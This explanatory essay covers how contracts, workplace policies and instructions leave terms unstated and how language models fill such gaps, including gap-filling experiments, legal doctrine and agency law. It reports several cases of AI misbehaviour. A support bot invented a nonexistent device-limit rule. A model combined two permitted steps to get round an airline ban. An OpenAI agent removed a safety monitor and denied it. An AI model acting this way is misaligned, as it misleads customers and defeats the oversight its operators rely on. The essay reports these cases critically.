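A model advising Ana's employer may answer "unknown", but it should specify what is unknown, because a question the contract doesn't cover can be easily settled by law.

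### Why the parties left it out

In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman describe three reasons commercial contracts omit terms, building on work Allan Farnsworth published in 1968.

The parties may have disagreed. Perhaps the taxi firm wanted the full fare for every cancelled trip, the employer wanted to pay nothing, and neither would give up the deal over it. Companies in this position often leave the matter out or agree on a vague phrase such as "reasonable efforts". A reader then has no shared intention to discover, and a court that supplies a term gives one side something it didn't win in the negotiations. Omri Ben-Shahar has proposed that when parties leave a deal incomplete on purpose, courts should favour the defendant, who here would be the employer.

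The parties may instead have had an understanding that wasn't worth writing down. Both companies might have assumed that the employer pays for a driver's time, and thought that a clause would cost more in lawyers' fees than the occasional dispute. Rasmusen adds that clauses take effort to read. Some people avoid proposing a clause about disputes because it could make them look eager to sue. In all these cases an answer exists, and the reader may be able to find it in the rest of the contract, in the companies' past dealings with each other, or in a legal default that suited them both.

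A contract may also omit a term because nobody thought of it. Arbel and Hoffman mention the Ever Given, the container ship that got stuck in the Suez Canal. The parties agreed nothing about such an event, but their contract is still evidence a reader can use to predict what they would have agreed. If the employer already bears the cost of traffic jams and late passengers, it might well have accepted the cost of storms too.

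The contract alone rarely shows why a term is missing. An earlier draft with a crossed-out cancellation clause would suggest that the parties disagreed about it, but a model can't determine from the signed version whether such a draft exists.

The legal scholar Randy Barnett has argued that silence can be indirect consent to the legal default. This is plausible if the parties know what the default is. *The Sound of Silence*, by Choi, Gulati and Ball, examines "sandbagging", where the parties couldn't be sure. A buyer sandbags when it buys a company knowing that some of the seller's assurances are false, then sues over them. As the three explain in a post about the article, the Delaware Supreme Court noted in a 2018 footnote that it had never decided whether a buyer may do this. Commentators urged lawyers to write an express clause, but in a study of 3,642 public agreements from 2010 to 2025,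 the share that were silent on sandbagging rose to 72%. Because the law was unsettled, the parties' silence can't have been consent to an established rule.

### What the law supplies

Legislatures write many defaults in advance. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (2015) traces one of the best known to the Uniform Sales Act of 1909, which 36 American states adopted. Under that act, anyone who bought goods by description from a seller who dealt in such goods automatically received a guarantee of merchantable quality, unless the seller disclaimed it. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which now governs most American sales of goods, has a similar rule. It also supplies a reasonable price or time when the contract specifies none. If Ana's employer buys a coffee machine under a contract that doesn't mention quality, a model that infers there is no guarantee is over-closing.

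Buyers seem to take some account of such defaults. Arbel and Hoffman cite a field experiment by Yair Listokin (2010), who estimated that buyers price a contract's silence about warranties much as they price the UCC's default warranties. This fits the view that people treat silence as including the default, but we can't tell from the price alone whether they know the rule or just expect goods to work.

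When a contract omits a term, lawmakers usually try to supply the one most parties would want. But some scholars also defend "penalty defaults", terms that at least one party will dislike, because they give that party a reason to raise the subject and put the real terms in writing. A penalty default is therefore not evidence of what the parties wanted.

When no ready-made rule applies, a court may imply a term for the particular deal. English courts have two classic tests:

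- **Business efficacy.** In *The Moorcock* (1889), the court held that the owners of a wharf had promised to take reasonable care that ships could lie there safely. The contract for the use of the wharf didn't mention this, but the deal would have been unworkable without it.
- **The officious bystander.** *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939) imagines somebody interrupting the negotiations to suggest the missing term. The court implies the term if both sides would have testily replied, "Oh, of course!"

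The taxi firm would probably fail both tests. The contract works without a fee for waiting, and if a bystander had suggested one, only the taxi firm would have been certain to say "of course". Even a sensible term fails the bystander test unless both sides would have found it obvious.

American courts can imply terms more freely. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer gave Wood the exclusive right to market her goods in return for a share of the profits. The contract didn't expressly require Wood to do any marketing. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found an implied promise to make reasonable efforts, partly because the exclusive right and the profit share made little sense without one.

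Section 204 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, is more general. If the parties have omitted a term that is essential to determining their rights, the court supplies one that is "reasonable in the circumstances". According to the official comment, the court first considers what the contract means and how likely the parties were to have used a particular term. It turns to community standards of fairness only if the parties had not agreed on the point. A judge following this approach might order the employer to pay for the hour the driver spent waiting.

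Courts sometimes refuse to supply a missing term. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), New York's highest court wouldn't enforce a promise of a "fair share" of profits because it was too indefinite. A Delaware judge wrote in 2014, "Not all gaps should be filled." Scholars who agree, such as Robert Scott, doubt that courts can work out what the parties wanted without making too many mistakes. If they are right, it's better to hold parties to what they wrote and let them write more next time. This argument is stronger when the parties are companies with lawyers than when a painter quotes a customer a price on the back of an envelope.

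### When a list and a default disagree

Suppose the taxi contract also says, "The firm may charge extra for tolls, parking and heavy luggage." If *expressio unius* applies, the firm can't charge extra for waiting. But a court that saw the waiting fee as an omitted term might add a reasonable fee.

Only one of these approaches can be right for a given question. If the list excludes a waiting fee, the court has no missing term to supply. So the reader has to decide what the list covers before looking for a default. Drivers often wait for late passengers, so whoever listed the extra charges probably thought of ordinary waiting and left it out on purpose. They are less likely to have thought of a storm that closes the airport. The list could therefore rule out a fee when Ana oversleeps without settling whether one is due when there is a storm.

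Many contracts contain an entire-agreement clause, also called a merger or integration clause, stating that the document is the whole agreement between the parties. It works rather like a database's completeness statement, but covers only what the parties promised each other. If a salesman for the taxi firm once emailed that cancellations are free, and the contract doesn't repeat this, the employer will usually have trouble relying on the email.

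The entire-agreement clause doesn't normally stop the law from adding its own terms, which is one reason software licences often contain both such a clause and a separate disclaimer of implied warranties. The clause also doesn't make the list of extra charges exhaustive. It does make it less likely that the companies dealt with the missing waiting fee in another document. But a model that took "entire agreement" to mean that nobody owes anything the contract doesn't mention would be misapplying the closed-world assumption.

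### Recognising silence and filling it

A model needs to recognise that a contract omits a term before it can supply that term. ContractNLI, a collection of annotated non-disclosure agreements, tests this first step. The model reads an agreement and a statement, such as that the recipient may share confidential information with its employees, and must decide whether the agreement entails the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

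"Not mentioned" is close to this report's definition of silence. The label is the same whether a statute settles the question, a court would imply a term, or the question remains open. A model could therefore label every statement correctly and still give a client the wrong advice about what happens next.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman took real, signed contracts, hid one clause in each, and asked people and models to predict from the remaining text what the parties had agreed. Because they knew the hidden clauses, they could mark the answers.

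The main experiment used three contracts from American court files. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. The models couldn't search the web or use other tools.

### The rapper's cancelled show

One contract was between a talent agency and the Chicago rapper Polo G, whose name the researchers removed. He was to receive $40,000 plus travel expenses for a performance on a European tour. The agency would arrange the show with a local promoter and earn a commission. Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute over whether the agency still gets its commission if the artist slips and falls shortly before the concert and has to cancel.

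Readers saw all but one sentence of the contract. The rest of that sentence's paragraph provided that the agency had met its obligations once it had brokered a deal with the promoter. The hidden sentence entitled the agency to its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was to blame.

The readers chose from four answers, in random order:

- No, because without a show there is no fee from which to pay a commission.
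- No, because a medical emergency cancels all payment obligations.
- Yes, the full commission, because the agency successfully brokered the deal.
- Yes, but only part of it.

The third answer is correct. Readers who chose it then had to say when the agency would lose its commission, which would happen only after serious misconduct or extreme carelessness.

Only 32.2% of the lay readers got the first question right, when guessing would give 25%. The leading models scored above 90%. But another section of the contract, which everyone could read, contained the sentence "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." Arbel and Hoffman point out that this leaves open how much commission is due and whether gross negligence matters. But it rules out both "no" answers, so a reader who found it only had to choose between all of the commission and part of it. The models may have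 done well here mainly because they read a long contract carefully, which is useful but different from working out a term the contract omits.

Across the three contracts, lay readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and models 88%. The differences between the human groups weren't statistically significant. About 26% of the people answered both the first question and the follow-up correctly, compared with 54% of the model runs.

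In the hardest contract for the models, a tea company had told its bottle supplier to expect demand for 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. The hidden clause made the tea company pay for stock produced from its forecasts. Lawyers did worse on this than lay readers, mostly because they assumed the common arrangement, in which only signed purchase orders count. The models did about as well as lay readers on the main question, but all 84 runs that answered it correctly got the follow-up question about price wrong. In 81 of them the model chose the contract price, which was printed in the first section.

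### How much did the models learn from the contract?

A model might predict a hidden clause from the rest of the contract or from its knowledge of what such contracts usually contain. To find out which the models used, Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test but gave them only each contract's title and a description of the dispute. They also rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, so that a buyer-friendly deal became seller-friendly, and kept the questions the same. The table compares these results with the models' original score and with a later test on 119 recent contracts, which companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Each question had four possible answers.

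| What the models read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three original contracts, one clause hidden in each | 88% |
| Only the titles of those contracts | 68% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 recent contracts, one clause hidden in each | 87% |

An accuracy of 68% is surprisingly high for models that hadn't seen the contracts. On the bottle contract and on an agreement between an injured worker and a law firm, the models did no worse without the text. The whole drop came from the rapper's contract, where accuracy fell to just above chance. So the experiment's clearest evidence that the models used the text comes from a contract with a sentence that nearly states the answer.

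The rewritten contracts are better evidence. A model that ignored the text and relied on custom should have done badly on them, but the models were right 60% of the time, so the wording clearly informed their answers. They still stuck to the usual terms too often, and Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate".

The original result, from three documents, held across the 119 contracts, with every model scoring between 84% and 92%. Memory can't explain this, at least for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, because companies filed 112 of the contracts after those two models finished training, and both models scored about the same on the newer contracts as they did overall. Scores varied more by type of contract than by model, from 98% for promissory notes, which are highly standardised, to 61% for clauses on who covers whose losses.

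Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier, since the right answer is among the options. In another test, on 145 contracts, models had to write the missing clause. Another model graded the answers and judged 53% successful when the models saw only a description of the dispute. Adding the rest of the contract raised this to 61%. The same test included a yes-or-no question about who should win. On the disputes that models usually got wrong without the contract, seeing it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance.

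### Clauses that reverse the default

For anyone relying on these predictions, the most important result is that the six models were much less accurate when a hidden clause reversed the usual market or legal default. Arbel and Hoffman report in a footnote that the models were right 59.8% of the time on such clauses, compared with 93.6% on clauses that matched the default. They had a model classify the 119 clauses, and they treat the result as suggestive because even experts might disagree about some of the classifications.

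These figures and the overall accuracy of 87.4% imply that about 97 clauses matched the default and 22 reversed it. A reader who knew every default and always chose it would have scored about 82% without reading any of the contracts, only five or six points below the models.

Correctly predicting the default is also of limited use, because if the contract is silent and the parties agreed nothing unusual, a court can apply the default without a model. A prediction makes a difference only when it departs from the default. The models correctly identified an average of about 13 of the 22 unusual clauses, but they also gave an answer other than the default for about 6 of the 97 ordinary ones. So when a model predicted an unusual clause, it was right at most about two times in three. That could justify asking the parties more questions, but it is a weak basis for ordering one of them to pay.

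Still, 60% is well above the 25% that guessing would give, and a model that only reproduced standard terms would have got almost none of these clauses right. The models do detect signs of an unusual deal, but they miss many, and often the same ones. All six failed on the same five contracts, and on two of those they gave the same wrong answer. One licence, for example, let the licensee pass its rights on to anybody without asking the licensor. Agreement between several models is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent experts.

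### From a hidden clause to a missing one

The experiments hid clauses that the parties had negotiated and signed, so they did not test contracts that lacked a term from the start. Negotiating the hidden clauses probably affected other terms in the contract. If the agency insisted on its commission for cancelled shows, for example, the artist may have asked for a higher fee or better travel in return. Parties who never discuss cancellation make no such trade, so the rest of their contract gives a reader less evidence about the missing term.

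The readers also knew that a clause was missing, which changes what they should infer from the rest. For example, one visible clause in the agreement with the injured worker gave the law firm special protection if the client dismissed it after receiving a written settlement offer. In the dispute, the client settled directly with his employer and then told the firm he no longer needed it. One wrong answer was that the firm gets paid only if it had obtained a written offer, which is roughly what *expressio unius* would suggest. The hidden clause gave the firm its full percentage anyway.

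A reader who knows of a hidden clause on settlements shouldn't conclude much from the visible one. But if the complete agreement had no such clause, the protection for one situation would be a reason to think the firm had no similar protection in others, so the better answer could be the opposite even though the visible words were the same.

The test also has no cases where the right answer is that the parties reached no agreement. A model that always supplies a term confidently can get full marks, even though it would invent a deal if the contract recorded an unresolved disagreement. A test with only unanswerable questions has the reverse problem, because a model that never answers can get full marks.

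Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their gaps are artificial. But they argue that drafters follow familiar types of deal and allocate risks consistently across clauses, so it would be surprising if written and unwritten terms were very different. They say they aren't sure whether hidden clauses are harder or easier to predict than unwritten ones. Parties tend to write down what isn't obvious, which would make hidden clauses harder to predict. But models have seen a great many written clauses, and the omissions that reach court may more often involve surprises and old disagreements.

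They limit their claim to terms that the parties agreed but didn't write down, or would have agreed if they had thought about them. They suspect that most live disputes involve such terms, but call that a guess. Their reply is fairly convincing when two experienced companies had an unwritten understanding. It doesn't help when the parties disagreed, and the model usually can't tell from the contract whether an omission reflects an understanding or a disagreement.

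### Should a court ask a model?

Before this experiment, Arbel and Hoffman had proposed in *Generative Interpretation* (2023) that courts use language models to estimate what contracts mean and fill gaps in them. The following year Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, and described the exchange in a published opinion.

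In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that such answers are unreliable and that nobody has shown they measure legal meaning. They reran an example from the 2023 proposal, in which a prenuptial agreement made a payment depend on the length of the marriage. The agreement treated the marriage as ending when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, so the question was which filing counted.

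The original model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. A later version of the same model made "first" more than twice as likely as "second". Small changes in the model's own wording also changed which word was more likely, from "first" in "the ___ filing" to "second" in "the date of the ___ filing". When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple choice, GPT-3.5 chose option A almost regardless of its content.

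Those models are now very old. Arbel and Hoffman's newer study used better ones, shuffled the answers and found that the models mostly agreed with one another. The specific failures may therefore be gone, but the general worry remains. Arbel and Hoffman discuss a study by Jonathan Choi (not the Choi who studied sandbagging), who found that models' legal judgements are sensitive to how the question is phrased. They calculate from Choi's figures that 2,000 rewordings rarely changed GPT-4.1's verdict in three of five disputes, but that between 28% and 52% of the rewordings changed it in the other two. They reply that human respondents in Choi's study also disagreed a lot. That is fair, but a party can try many prompts to get the verdict it wants far more easily than it can try many judges.

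Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, also found that very subtle changes to a prompt, which a judge might make without noticing, can lead to opposite answers. They conclude that judges shouldn't ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found at best a moderate correlation between models' and people's answers to questions of legal interpretation.

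Grimmelmann and colleagues argued that no experiment could show whether a model's interpretation is correct, because legal meaning has no accessible answer key. Hiding a clause answers part of this criticism well, because it provides an answer key for what the parties wrote. It can't show who ought to bear the cost of a storm that neither company considered, which is partly a question of fairness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's answer to a legal question can present a value judgement as fact and leave out the rival interpretations that the dispute is about.

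Arbel and Hoffman would let each side offer a model's prediction as evidence, as long as that side discloses the model, version, settings and prompt so that the other side can run its own test. They don't want models to replace judges. They also suggest that parties could name a model in the contract. Both companies could then ask the model about closed airports before signing, which would change what the contract's silence means. If they left the contract unchanged, they might both have liked the prediction, or the employer might have disliked it and kept quiet to save the deal. In the second case, the silence would again hide a disagreement.

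Waldon and colleagues prefer to use models as sparring partners that help a judge find overlooked arguments. A model could help Ana's employer in the same way. It could report that the contract doesn't mention closed airports, quote the list of extra charges, identify the default under the contract's governing law, and give the best argument for each company. If the employer also wants to know what the two companies would have agreed to, the model can answer, but it should label the answer a prediction and ask whether anybody kept the earlier drafts.

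## Policies that do not mention the act

A policy can leave it unclear what people may do, just as a contract that omits a term can leave it unclear who pays. For example, Ana's travel policy has no rule for or against taxis, so it is unclear whether she may take one if she arrives late at an unfamiliar station.

"Permitted" has two meanings, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright separated in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act has weak permission if no rule forbids it, and strong permission if a rule allows it. Many people would say that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted, but that is true only in the weak sense. Ana's taxi has only weak permission. A line such as "Staff may take taxis after 10 p.m." would give it strong permission.

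The difference between having no rule about something and expressly allowing it matters when somebody adds a rule. A taxi ban from Ana's manager conflicts with head office's rules only if those rules expressly allow taxis. In that case, Ana can object.

Von Wright pointed out that even when an authority strongly permits an act, it may only be tolerating it. It may also forbid other people to interfere with the act, or require somebody to make it possible. A company that lets its staff take taxis hasn't promised to pay for them, so staff can infer from the lack of a ban only that they may take one.

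### A truism or an extra rule

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used von Wright's distinction to criticise the popular principle in *Normative Systems* (1971). Take a set of rules N and an act that N doesn't forbid. The claim that the act is therefore permitted can mean two things:

- Weak: if N doesn't entail that the act is forbidden, then N doesn't entail that it is forbidden.
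- Strong: if N doesn't entail that the act is forbidden, then N entails that it is permitted.

The weak version is true of any set of rules, even an empty one, so Ana learns nothing from it. The strong version is false of her travel policy, which implies neither a ban on taxis nor permission to take them. It would become true if the company added a rule allowing everything the policy doesn't forbid, which philosophers call a closure rule. Someone with authority has to adopt such a rule, and they could just as well adopt one that forbids everything the policy doesn't allow.

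The jurist Hans Kelsen argued that a legal system has no gaps of this kind, because it permits whatever it doesn't forbid. A defender of Kelsen could add that weak permission is all Ana needs, since nobody can punish her for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. That is a good reply in criminal law, where an act is a crime only if a law already makes it one. But this protection is itself a closure rule, and Ana's employer may not have one, so a manager could still reprimand her for poor judgement.

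### Systems that refuse what they don't list

In computer security, an access policy usually forbids whatever it does not mention. If the access list for a folder names the finance team and the auditor, the server refuses everybody else without needing a rule against each person. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for this design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). If an administrator forgets to list somebody who needs the folder, that person soon complains. If the folder is instead open to everyone except banned users, a forgotten ban may go unnoticed for years.

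Some public bodies also have a closed list of powers. The European Union may act only within the powers its member states have given it, and the US Constitution reserves to the states or the people the powers it doesn't delegate to the federal government. People can still dispute what these lists allow. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could set up a bank, although the Constitution doesn't mention banks, because a bank was a suitable means of using the powers the Constitution does mention.

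Lawmakers can also reverse the default for acts the law doesn't mention. English councils used to be able to do only what a statute allowed, and in 1991 the House of Lords held that a London council's interest-rate swaps were void because no statute allowed them. The Localism Act 2011 now gives councils a general power to do what individuals may do, within limits.

The rule that anything not forbidden is allowed usually protects citizens from the state, but it can also protect the state at a citizen's expense. In 1979, James Malone, an antique dealer whose phone the authorities had tapped for the police, argued in an English court that no law authorised the tap. The judge, Robert Megarry, replied that none was needed, because no law forbade it. Five years later, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Malone's right to private life, partly because English law was too unclear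 about when officials could listen in.

### Booking the taxi

Most company policies have no closure rule to say whether an unmentioned act is allowed or forbidden, so a handbook with no default leaves the question open. An assistant can answer that the policy doesn't settle it, but if the assistant also books travel and someone requests a taxi the policy doesn't mention, it still has to book the taxi, refuse or ask somebody. The assistant should be surer before it acts when the stakes are higher, though the stakes don't change what the policy means.

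Suppose the assistant pays with the company's card, and p is the chance that the company would approve a booking. Making a booking the company would not have approved costs it L dollars. Refusing one it would have approved costs $60 in Ana's wasted time. The expected cost of booking is then (1 − p) × L, and the expected cost of refusing is p × 60, so booking is cheaper when p is greater than L ÷ (L + 60). If somebody in finance can answer, asking costs $5 of their time.

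| Booking | Loss if the company disapproves | If nobody can answer, book when p is above | Asking is cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train ticket with a $4 cancellation fee | $4 | 6% | never |
| Taxi | $40 | 40% | between 8% and 88% |
| Non-refundable flight | $540 | 90% | between 8% and 99% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The assistant should usually make a booking and report it if the company can easily undo it. If the loss would be large and permanent, it should ask first unless it is almost certain the company would approve. At eleven at night, when finance has gone home, it can reasonably book a taxi that the company would probably approve, but not an expensive flight. Buying the cheap train ticket is clearly justified only if the assistant reports it in time for somebody to cancel.

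The risk shifts to Ana if she pays for the taxi and claims the money later, because the company can still refuse to reimburse her. The assistant should tell her that the policy doesn't mention taxis and that she may not get the money back, and then let her decide.

Sometimes an act could harm a person who has no part in the decision. Suppose the assistant is arranging a shared taxi and considers giving the taxi firm a colleague's home address. The travel policy doesn't forbid this either, but the colleague would bear any harm and couldn't undo the disclosure. The policy is about expenses, so the lack of a ban is a very poor reason to share the address.

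### The support bot that invented a rule

A model that only answers questions can also do damage when a policy doesn't cover the question. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI model, which said that each subscription covered only one device as a security feature. This restriction didn't exist. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

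Cursor replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." The company said customers were free to use several machines, blamed the answer on a front-line support bot, and said it was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on the forum Hacker News and wrote that the company would now label AI replies to support emails.

Sam, Cursor's support bot, invented a rule against using two machines, which was worse than wrongly inferring a prohibition from silence. If it had answered "no" only because it found no permission, a customer could have asked which rule it relied on. Perhaps a restriction seemed likely because it would have explained the logouts, but Cursor didn't publish enough about the bot to confirm this. A better reply would have been that support had no record of a device limit and that an engineer should look into the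 logouts.

A bot can make the opposite mistake and invent a permission. If Ana's assistant told her that the company pays for taxis after 10 p.m. when no such rule existed, she would be happier with the answer but might have to pay for the ride herself.

Researchers have built tests from policies that sometimes don't answer the question, but the best-known tests are old. For ShARC, Saeidi and colleagues (2018) collected rules from official websites, such as the conditions for a benefit, and paired them with people's questions. A system could answer yes or no, ask a follow-up question, or reply that the rule was irrelevant. The last two options separate two reasons for not answering. The answer may depend on something the person hasn't mentioned, such as their age, or the rule may not address the question.

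In PrivacyQA, Ravichander and colleagues (2019) asked people to write questions about mobile apps without reading the apps' privacy policies, so some of the questions have no answer in the policy, as happens with real customers. The models in both studies are too old to show how current ones behave.

A practice that a privacy policy doesn't mention may still be illegal, and the company may still be doing it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, so it can't justify selling people's locations by pointing out that its policy doesn't forbid the sale. The company must also tell people who receives their data. But if an app's policy doesn't mention advertisers, a model can't conclude that the app sends them nothing, because the company may be breaking the law.

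No published results for current models seem to isolate workplace or customer-service policies that have no rule on the act in question. CROWN-QA includes invented policy rules, but it tests whether a source is complete, not whether acts the source doesn't mention are allowed. A direct test would ask models whether an act is allowed under a policy that doesn't mention it. Models would see the same policy with a clause allowing everything it doesn't forbid, with a clause forbidding everything it doesn't allow, and with neither clause. The right answers would be "yes", "no" and "the policy doesn't settle it", respectively.

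### Two allowed steps and a forbidden result

Models that act for customers sometimes have a closure rule. In τ-bench, a test by Yao and colleagues (2024), a model plays a service agent for a simulated airline or shop. Under its instructions, it must refuse requests that break the policy and pass the customer to a human when it can't handle a request with the available actions.

In a later version of the test, the airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy flights, so the designers expected the model to refuse a customer who wanted one. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had found that it could upgrade the ticket to a better cabin and then change the flight. The policy allowed both upgrades and changes to tickets in the better cabin, but it didn't address upgrading a ticket in order to change the flight.

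The test counted this as a failure. Anthropic considered the solution legitimate, but acknowledged that clever workarounds could count as gaming the rules in other settings. The better answer depends on the purpose of the ban. If the airline wants people to pay more for flexibility, a customer who buys the upgrade has done so. If it wants to stop people who bought the cheapest fare from ever changing their plans, the upgrade defeats the ban. A model that can't tell which purpose the airline has could describe the plan to a supervisor before carrying it out. A single reported case also doesn't show how often models find such workarounds or how often they are right to use them.

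### What developers want models to do

AI companies publish documents about how they want their models to behave, including in cases that nobody foresaw. The models don't always follow this guidance.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The passages of the new text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) warn against two opposite failures. One is following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases its users didn't anticipate. The other is privately deciding what somebody "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's own. For example, a model may point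 out that Ana might regret an angry email to the finance department, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her regret as her decision.

The revised Spec also covers some specific omissions. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless its instructions explicitly state otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. This closure rule covers one question, and it requires whoever knows that the effects aren't real to say so. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, explains that a model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. For instance, an agent with permission to pay bills automatically should check before it pays one with changed bank details.

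Mowshowitz complains that several principles already support the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples give little help with difficult cases. The bill seems to be one of these examples, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and any careful clerk would ask about them. A bill from the usual supplier that is 15% higher than last month's would be a harder case.

The version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier covers silence more broadly. In it, the company "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to its own system messages, developers and users, subject to fixed rules that none of them can override. This gives the remaining authority to people and their instructions rather than to the model, which settles cases where the Spec has no rule but the user has given an instruction. If the user hasn't given one, the model has to rely on the Spec's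 defaults and its own judgement. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, acknowledges that it leaves many questions unanswered, and asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given its text, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. When a user asks for something that a business's instructions neither cover nor exclude, Claude should generally help if this fits the spirit of those instructions. For example, a bot for a software product may answer a general coding question. Claude should be more cautious about drastic steps that nobody has authorised, and should preferably raise a concern or decline to continue instead.

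This default makes sense for a coding question, because a wrong guess does the business very little harm. It would be riskier for refunds. If a shop's instructions don't mention refunds after thirty days, granting one would give away the shop's money, and the lack of a prohibition is weak evidence that the shop would agree.

Microsoft puts more weight on restraint. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's draft code focuses on human control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. According to a September 2026 article in THE Journal, Microsoft wants a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that standard, the airline's agent should probably have refused to combine an upgrade with a change of flight. The standard is less helpful with Ana's taxi, because there is no rule to work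 around.

Mowshowitz notes that the Model Spec has a similar new instruction not to get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. So the companies differ less over deliberate evasion than over how freely a model should act when nobody has prohibited anything.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The agent was probably breaking a rule rather than misinterpreting something the Spec left unsaid, because OpenAI wants its models to support human oversight.

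Researchers have begun to measure compliance more systematically. *SpecEval* (2025) generates prompts from developers' published guidelines and uses a language model to judge the replies. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a guideline on being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests from OpenAI for how well models follow its Model Spec. Because such tests start from written guidelines, a model could do well on all of them and still behave badly in a situation no guideline covers.

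### What an agent may do without being told

Lawyers have long used agency law to handle incomplete instructions. It covers relationships in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act on their behalf and under their control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this framework to software that carries out tasks for a user. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must ask for consent and whether it may pass work to others.

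The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, bases an agent's authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. The agent has authority to do what the principal specifies or implies, and also what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. If a company tells an assistant to get Ana to a meeting across town, booking a taxi is plausibly incidental to the task even though nobody mentioned one, but buying her a car is not. If the company had banned taxis, the assistant would have no authority to book one, however useful the ride might be.

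This standard avoids both simple closure rules. The agent doesn't need express permission for every step, but it can't treat every act the principal forgot to forbid as authorised. Its weakness is that "reasonable" leaves a lot to judgement, and a model may be confident about a principal's wishes without good reason.

In an emergency, the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* lets an agent do what it reasonably believes is necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the principal. The emergency must be unforeseen and not covered by the instructions, and the agent must have no practicable way to reach the principal. If the last train breaks down and Ana would miss a contract signing, the rule could justify an expensive taxi, but an assistant that could have messaged the finance director can't rely on it.

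Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can also bind its principal without real authority if the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has it. A company that lets somebody run its customer service desk may therefore have to honour a promise it privately told that person not to make.

Existing agency law doesn't apply directly to a chatbot, because it defines an agent as a person and treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A company can still be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the bot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation, not agency. The case also didn't involve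 a gap in the airline's policy, since another page of its website had the correct rule.

A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to repay the loss and may lose their job. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. Developers can still train a model to infer what its principal would reasonably want. They can also limit what it can do, for example by giving Ana's assistant a payment card that declines any purchase over $100 until a person approves it.

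## Specifications and instructions that leave details out

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent, a model that can read and change a company's software, to write a script that exports the customer records to a spreadsheet. When a customer closes an account, the company's software keeps the record and fills in a column called "deleted on". The table has 12,000 rows, including 1,500 deleted accounts that Ana's request doesn't mention. Any script the agent writes will either export those accounts or leave them out.

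Perhaps any choice will do. If Ana only wants to check that a new spreadsheet program can open such a large file, she doesn't care which rows are in it, and asking her would waste her time.

Ana may instead expect the usual practice. If all six of the company's existing reports skip deleted accounts, a colleague who had worked there for a month would skip them too, and she may have thought this too obvious to mention. The agent can find this default by reading the code for the other reports.

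Or she may have forgotten about the deleted accounts, or never known that the table keeps them. If she wants to send a newsletter to everybody in the file, the company would write to 1,500 people who have left, some of whom may have asked it to stop. But if she wants the file for an auditor checking old refunds, it would be a mistake to leave out the deleted accounts.

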